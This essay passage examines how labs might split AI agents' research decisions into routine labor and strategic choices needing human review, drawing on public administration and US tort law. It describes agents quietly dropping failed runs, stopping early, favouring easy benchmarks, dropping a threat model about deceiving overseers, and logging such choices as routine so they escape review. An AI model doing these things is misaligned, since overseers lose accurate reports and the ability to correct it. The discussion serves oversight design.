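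A log of rejected options cannot include an option that never occurred to the agent. While DiscoveryAgent was studying immune cells, it had to identify paralogs, which are genes descended from a common ancestral gene. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so it treated all genes starting with "CD" as one family. This made no biological sense and undermined the conclusion of that round of research. A later audit found the mistake because the full record was available. The agent probably never considered another definition, in which case a log of only rejected alternatives would have had no entry for this choice.

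People can write their own list of threat models before they look at the agent's. If they read the agent's list first, they may simply approve it, as the agenda's author tends to do with suggested directions. Comparing the two lists reveals any threat that only one side thought of, but not a threat that both missed or a difference in meaning. Both lists might include "deception", for instance, while the agent tests only for false answers to factual questions.

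People can also approve stopping rules in advance as part of a plan. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026) proposes a "study contract" that fixes a study's question, data, metrics and stopping rules, and lists every run the agent is supposed to carry out. If the contract calls for 24 runs and only 20 succeed, the agent has to account for the other four. The agent can still adapt its work as results come in, because the contract can specify which changes it may make without asking again.

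This would catch an agent that quietly dropped its failures or stopped as soon as the numbers looked good. Such omissions are very hard to see in a finished study. Waks and Glocker gave 18 AI judges eight faulty study packages without the contracts. When a package contradicted itself, for example by giving the methods under comparison unequal computing budgets, 16 to 18 of the judges flagged it. When a package lacked a metric that the contract required, only one judge did. The judges never declared a faulty package sound. They often declined to give a verdict, which was sensible because nobody could know without the contract whether the missing metric was required.

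A contract can't make up for a bad rule. If people approve a threshold that is too lenient, the agent can follow the contract and still declare success too early. Ten papers that share one doubtful assumption could each comply with their own contract. Agents may also draft the contracts, which brings back the problem of rubber-stamping. Even so, the contract stage is a better time to review the agent's choices, because there is less to read and no attractive result that might make reviewers reluctant to change them.

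All of these measures help people notice a choice, but agenda control also depends on who writes the alternatives. DiscoveryAgent addresses this directly by letting a scientist select, edit or replace the next hypothesis between rounds of research. In the study of immune cells, the system's initial hypotheses often needed substantial editing before they addressed a biologically meaningful question.

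It is unclear how much this steering improves the results. On the protein task, the steered version predicted the effects of mutations slightly better than the autonomous one, with a median correlation of 0.551 against 0.531. Queen and colleagues caution that the versions also used different models and budgets, so steering may not explain the gain. But steering does keep the number of human decisions manageable. In another project, an astronomer directed 16 rounds of work in which the system trained 190 versions of a model for estimating the distances of galaxies. One person can think hard about 16 decisions, although each one after the first depends partly on the system's reports of earlier rounds.

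## Proposed tests for separating labor from strategy

One person can think hard about 16 decisions, but someone first has to pick them out of the thousands that agents make. A lab could sort decisions by who set the goal they serve, whether anyone can check the result, how easily the lab can reverse them, whether a different reasonable choice would have changed the conclusion, or what type of decision they are.

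To compare these tests, suppose an agent is trying to reduce deception in a model. It picks a learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, and a benchmark for deception. When it runs low on compute, it drops one threat model, in which the model deceives its overseers to protect a hidden objective. It then declares the deception fixed. If a strategic decision is one that guides many others and affects the final outcome, the learning rate is normally labor and the other three choices are strategic. A good test would classify the four choices this way without anyone having to know the answer beforehand.

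### Who set the goal

The simplest test treats a choice as labor if it serves a goal that a person set. OpenAI's plan to leave people "deciding what is worth doing" relies on something like this. A much older version comes from public administration. In *The Study of Administration*, Woodrow Wilson (1887) wrote that politics sets the tasks for administration, but that administrative questions are not political ones. Wilson thought lawmakers should settle the general plans and officials should choose the means. His examples of administration include delivering the mail, assessing taxes and hanging a criminal. He wanted officials to use their own judgment in this work, as a cook does when a household trusts him with the fires and the ovens.

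A person set the goal of reducing deception, and all four of the agent's choices serve it, so all four count as labor under this test. But a choice of means can change the goal. Once the agent has picked a benchmark, "less deception" means a better score on that benchmark, and dropping a threat model narrows the goal further.

Wilson admitted that the line between politics and administration was hard to trace through a real government, and that much administration goes about "incognito". Later critics doubted that it ran between politicians and officials. According to the encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG), the political scientist Herbert Simon distinguished value judgments about final goals from factual judgments about how to achieve them in *Administrative Behavior*. Officials make both kinds, often within one decision. When the agent drops a threat model, it makes a factual judgment about how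 much compute the tests need and a value judgment about whether the danger justifies using that much. Dwight Waldo, another critic of the 1940s, objected that even the search for efficient means isn't neutral, because a method can only be efficient for some purpose.

The old ideal for officials was "neutral competence". The thesis chapter *Heterodox Criticisms* points out that this phrase combines staying out of politics with being good at the job. Labs need both from an agent, and evidence of one isn't evidence of the other. A high benchmark score shows some competence, but not that the agent picked the benchmark fairly.

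A lab can fix the test by having people state the goal in a form that a program can score, as Anthropic did in August. The agent then no longer chooses the benchmark, but this doesn't help anyone classify the choices it still makes.

### Whether anyone can check the result

Another option is to call a choice labor if someone can cheaply tell whether the agent got it right. Africa lists cheap checking first among five properties that determine how quickly AI takes over a research task. The others are a clear specification, fast feedback, plenty of training data, and how many fields the task draws on. These tend to go together, so he sorts research into four categories:

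- Specified technical execution, such as running a set of benchmarks on a new model.
- Open-ended technical work within one field, such as designing a new test for sycophancy.
- Formalization, which turns a vague concern into a precise question.
- Conceptual and strategic judgment, such as deciding what the field should work on, or weighing many kinds of evidence to judge how far to trust a model.

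Africa suspects that strategic judgment will be the last skill to be automated because it combines technical, empirical, philosophical and institutional knowledge. His evidence is mostly negative. People who expected AI to automate experiments did not claim the same about strategy, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster whose threat modeling Africa rates highly, described an entirely human-driven method. One person Africa heard from thought humans might have no better judgment than AIs by the end of 2026, which he considered highly speculative. The weak scores on TASTE fit his view, though the benchmark covers only a small part of strategy.

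The categories sort the four cases sensibly. Picking a learning rate is execution, since the agent can try several and see which works best. Running a benchmark is also execution, but deciding whether it measures the kind of deception that matters is formalization. Dropping a threat model is strategic judgment. Declaring a failure fixed spans several categories. Anyone can check whether a score passed a threshold, but deciding what evidence would be enough is formalization, and deciding how far to trust the model afterwards is strategic judgment.

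However, Africa's categories are forecasts of what AI will be able to do, which may differ from what people can check. More training data could make an agent a better strategist without making its strategy easier to verify. The boundary between labor and strategy will also move as a lab's tools improve, so the lab would need to redo its classification. For example, Africa thinks that a tool that quickly turned formal definitions into testable predictions would make formalization more like ordinary technical work.

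Checkability doesn't quite measure whether a choice is strategic either, since some strategic choices are easy to check and some trivial ones are hard to check. It is closer to a test of whether a lab would be deferring to the AI, which may be more useful to know when deciding what to hand over.

### Where working scientists draw the line

Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026) reports on the research institute's interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists outside alignment. Many of them wanted agents to process large datasets, write code, document procedures and handle repetitive administration. These tasks are close to Africa's specified execution. But besides a correct answer, the scientists wanted to know which sources an agent had left out, whether it had followed the method they asked for, and which files it had opened. Ai2 groups their concerns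 under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency.

The scientists interviewed differed on which tasks to give AI. According to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026), one biologist declined to use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist saw potential in automating routine descriptions of methods and results. The right choice also depended on who was doing the work, since automating a familiar procedure might save an experienced scientist time, but a trainee might learn more from doing it by hand.

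That last point matters for checkability because people learn to check research partly by doing research. One early-career biologist told Ai2 about deliberately limiting AI use while learning skills they would teach to future students. If a lab delegated all the work its staff could check, fewer of them might be able to check it after some years.

Ai2 called its study exploratory, and 17 people from an existing network can't represent scientists in general. Scientists' behavior also differs somewhat from what some of them say. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analyzed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists who were exploring research directions often asked the AI what to investigate. When they were developing a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it.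 So they asked for suggestions more often on the broader choice, which most accounts would call more strategic. The messages don't show what the scientists decided, so they may have rejected most of those suggestions.

### Whether the lab can cheaply reverse it

A lab might let agents make any choice that it can easily undo. Roughly, a mistaken choice costs

r + h × t

where r is the cost of undoing it, h is the harm it does each week, and t is the number of weeks before someone corrects it. All three are usually small for a learning rate.

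The other cases are harder because the decisions become more difficult to reverse over time. A benchmark is easy to replace on the first day, but after agents have spent months tuning methods to it, replacing it means redoing the comparisons. A claim that a failure has been fixed is also easy to retract at first, but later the people who worked on the problem have moved elsewhere and other results depend on the claim.

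Dropping a threat model is the most misleading case, because a lab that looked only at r would hand over this decision first. The lab can restore the missing tests at any time before release, perhaps with a week's compute, so r is tiny. But t may be very long, because when nobody runs the tests, there are no surprising results to remind people of them.

By this test, all four choices look like labor on the day the agent makes them. Reversibility is more useful for deciding when to review a choice, and doesn't determine who should have made it. A lab could require that a named person review every dropped threat model before any release, and that agents retest every fix after further training. These requirements would limit t.

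### Whether another reasonable choice would have changed the conclusion

The lab could instead rerun the work with a different choice and see whether the conclusion changes. This can catch strategic choices that look like details, such as whether to measure trading volume in dollars or in shares.

This test can count even the choice of a learning rate as strategic. Suppose the agent tries a promising training method at a learning rate ten times too high, the training fails, and the agent reports that the method doesn't work. If the lab then abandons that line of research, the agent's choice of learning rate has changed the lab's research direction. In most experiments, a slightly different rate would not have that effect. The same kind of choice can therefore be labor in one experiment and strategy in another, so a list of task types would not reliably separate the two.

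The test works well for choosing benchmarks. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a talk from the AI safety organization FAR.AI, describes research agents that chose easier benchmarks over representative ones. Running a second benchmark can reveal the problem, as it did in August for a defense against prompt injection. The test also works for declaring a failure fixed, since a lab can check whether the claim holds under a stricter threshold.

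The proposed test fails for the dropped threat model, at least in its simple form. The agent dropped the threat model's tests because it lacked the resources to run them, so there are no results to examine. A lab can still ask whether any plausible result would have changed its conclusion. If the conclusion is that the model is safe to release, the answer is clearly yes, even without running the tests. But the answer is also yes for hundreds of other tests the lab lacks the resources to run, so someone still has to choose among them.

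Rerunning work takes compute, and trying every combination of choices soon requires too much of it. Changing one choice at a time takes much less, but it misses cases where the conclusion changes only if two choices change together. Somebody also has to list the reasonable alternatives, and the reruns will miss any that nobody thought of.

A changed conclusion doesn't prove that the choice was strategic. If a model gives false answers 0.98% of the time and the threshold is 1%, a different random seed could reverse the verdict, yet picking a seed doesn't require a manager. The agent should report that the result is too close to call.

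### What class of decision it belongs to

A lab can also ask whether agents do well enough on that kind of choice in general, rather than judge a single choice. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) work out when delegating such choices makes sense. In their model, a principal weighs an agent's accuracy, how closely its values match hers, and its reach, meaning the problems and options open to it. She may be uncertain about all three.

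Universal delegation means she is willing to hand over any decision problem at all. For every option a in every problem, she must expect

value of the agent's choice ≥ value of a

where she measures value by her own goals. Herrmann and colleagues prove that this requires near-perfect alignment. Suppose she learned exactly what the agent believes and wants. Whenever she would then prefer one option to another, the agent would have to prefer it too.

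One of their examples shows how delegation can go wrong. A box is equally likely to hold −5, 3 or 8 points for Alice, who can open it or leave it and get nothing. If she always opens it, she averages 2 points. Bob knows more because he learns one value that isn't in the box. But when a box is opened, he gets either 4 points more than Alice or 3 fewer, and she doesn't know which. If she lets him decide, she averages about 1.92 points, so she should decide for herself.

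Suppose Bob gets only half a point more than Alice does. He will make exactly the choices she would make with his information, so she will average 2.33 and his misalignment will do no harm with this box. But he will also open a box that is certain to lower Alice's score by a quarter of a point. Universal delegation includes every such box, so even a small difference in values will matter somewhere. Alice can tolerate the difference if she delegates only boxes of the first kind.

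In this model, the total harm from mistakes matters, not their number. In an invented example, a lab faces 1,000 decisions, and a mistake does 1 unit of harm on most of them but 100 units on a few. People make 100 minor mistakes and two serious ones, for a total of 300. Agents make 20 minor mistakes and five serious ones, for a total of 520. Leaving every decision to the agents would therefore do more harm than leaving them all to people, although the agents make about a quarter as many mistakes. If the agents take the low-stakes decisions and people keep the high-stakes ones, the total falls to 220.

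This is the best argument for partial deference, but it assumes that the lab can tell beforehand which decisions are high-stakes. Experience helps when similar decisions recur often. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could learn by trial and error when to delegate, but they note that this becomes less practical as the stakes rise. A lab can watch agents pick thousands of learning rates, but it can't safely use trial and error to learn how often they are wrong about a dangerous model.

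The model treats both parties as ideally rational, which real AI systems are not. Herrmann and colleagues reply that if universal delegation requires near-perfect alignment even between ideally rational parties, less transparent systems will only make it harder. This reply supports the warning about universal delegation better than it supports the conclusion that particular kinds of problem can be delegated. A real agent's values may shift with the context, so good results on one kind of problem may not last after a change in the agent's instructions or training.

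By this test, picking a learning rate is easy to delegate, and so is picking a benchmark from a list that people have approved. But picking from all existing benchmarks gives an agent much more room to favor easy ones. Mistakes in dropping threat models or declaring failures fixed are rare but serious, and an agent with even a slight bias toward finishing its task would tend to make them.

### The same decision under two descriptions

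Whether a decision counts as labor or strategy depends on how it is described. An agent that drops a threat model for lack of compute is allocating resources, as agents routinely do, but it is also deciding to leave a danger untested.

American courts have struggled with the same problem. A federal law lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, but an exception for "discretionary functions" protects judgments based on public policy. Thomas Gaubert, the largest shareholder of a failed Texas savings and loan association, sought $100 million. He alleged that federal regulators had been negligent in choosing the association's new managers and in helping to run it. The appeals court held that the exception covered the regulators' policy decisions but not their "operational actions", and that their actions became operational when they began to advise on management.

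In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that distinction because running a business day to day also requires judgment, which can serve public policy. The test depends on the nature of the action and whether it is "susceptible to policy analysis", regardless of the level at which someone takes it. Even mediating salary disputes at the association qualified. The Court left some discretion outside the exception. An official who drives to a meeting makes choices constantly, but a careless collision has nothing to do with regulatory policy. Similarly, choosing a learning rate requires discretion but usually has nothing to do with research strategy.

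The exception shields policy choices from second-guessing by judges, whereas a lab wants people to second-guess an agent's strategic choices. A broad definition of policy therefore reduces review in court but would increase it in a lab. The Court's reasoning about levels still applies, though. An agent can make a strategic choice in the middle of a routine task, so where a choice occurs in the workflow doesn't determine whether it is strategic.

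Appeals courts also disagreed about whether the exception covers decisions about allocating resources. Justice White, who later wrote the *Gaubert* opinion, pointed this out in his 1987 dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear *Brown v. United States*. A lack of money or compute can leave no choice, but more often it means that someone preferred to spend the resources on something else.

Justice Scalia agreed with the outcome in *Gaubert* but thought the level of a decision was often relevant. If a dock foreman decides to pack fertilizer bags tightly, the discretionary function exception doesn't apply, even if he carefully weighed cost against safety, because weighing them isn't his job. The exception does cover the same decision by the Secretary of Agriculture, whose job includes weighing them. Scalia also reasoned that choosing between speed and safety may be a policy choice, but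 the government doesn't expect its drivers to make it case by case.

Labs could decide in advance which choices agents have no authority to make, whatever their reasons. An agent that ran out of compute would then have to let the lab choose which threat model to drop. *Susceptible to Faulty Analysis* (1997), a law article critical of *Gaubert*, proposes protecting only decisions by officials who were authorized to consider policy and actually did so. A lab could apply the same two tests to each dropped threat model. Formal authority alone wouldn't be enough, since a manager might sign the decision without thinking about it.

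### Whether a vague line is good enough

Defenders of the distinction can reply that a boundary doesn't have to be sharp. Drivers know when to use their headlights even though nobody can name the minute when day becomes night. Wilson thought that roughly definite criteria were enough. *The politics of the politics-administration dichotomy* argues that the distinction fails as an ideal and as a description of how government works, but remains useful for analysis.

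The legal record on the distinction between planning and operational decisions is mixed. According to a brief by the U.S. Department of Justice, one federal appeals court had used the distinction but expressly rejected it in 1985. Yet six years after *Gaubert*, the Fifth Circuit still said in *Bram C. Coumou v. United States of America* (1997) that courts generally draw this line. Judges evidently found the distinction hard to give up, which may mean that it is useful or only that it is familiar.

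An imperfect test can still save work. Suppose agents make 1,000 choices a week, ten of them strategic, and a test catches 95% of the strategic choices while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. People would review about 59 choices instead of 1,000 and miss one strategic choice every two weeks on average. Whether that is acceptable depends on which choices they miss, but it is much better than reviewing 59 choices at random.

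So vagueness alone is no reason to give up the distinction between labor and strategy. The main difficulty in these cases is that a clearly strategic decision, such as dropping a threat model, can be logged as routine labor. Anyone who read "nobody will test whether this model deceives its overseers" would see that the decision was strategic, but it may appear in the log as "skipped 12 runs, compute limit". Agents usually write those descriptions, and if their training rewards finishing without interruptions, it may favor wording that doesn't prompt a review. The boundary between labor and strategy could therefore shift in response to the rewards.

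### Which tests hold up

The table shows how each test classifies the four choices.

| | Who set the goal | Can someone check it | Is it cheap to reverse | Would another choice change the conclusion | Class of decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking a learning rate | Labor | Labor | Labor | Usually labor | Labor |
| Picking a benchmark | Labor | Running it is labor; judging what it measures is strategy | Labor at first, strategy once others rely on it | Strategy if a second benchmark disagrees | Labor from an approved list, otherwise strategy |
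| Dropping a threat model for lack of compute | Labor | Strategy | Labor until release | Unknown without the tests; strategy if a bad result would matter | Strategy, if described as leaving a danger untested |
| Declaring a failure fixed | Labor | Passing the threshold is labor; judging the evidence is strategy | Labor until people act on it | Strategy if a reasonable threshold reverses it | Strategy |

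Asking who set the goal doesn't separate labor from strategy in any of the cases, so a lab shouldn't rely on it. Reversibility doesn't separate them at the time the agent makes its choice either, so it is useful only for scheduling reviews.

Checkability is enough for a learning rate, with a few reruns when the agent reports that a method failed. For a benchmark, the best evidence comes from trying another one, which the lab can do after the agent has chosen. The claim that a failure is fixed needs two of the tests. A program can check the score against a threshold that people set, and rerunning the analysis with other reasonable definitions shows whether the claim depends on the agent's definitions. A person should then decide whether the evidence is enough, because an agent's mistakes here would be serious and the lab would have few chances to learn from them.

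For the dropped threat model, only the class of decision gives a usable answer, and only if people define the class before the agent describes the choice. They could do this with a rule that agents may never remove a threat from the list. The rule would be easy to enforce because a program can compare the list at the start of a project with the list at the end. It would not catch a threat that nobody thought of, or one that an agent kept on the list but tested too narrowly.
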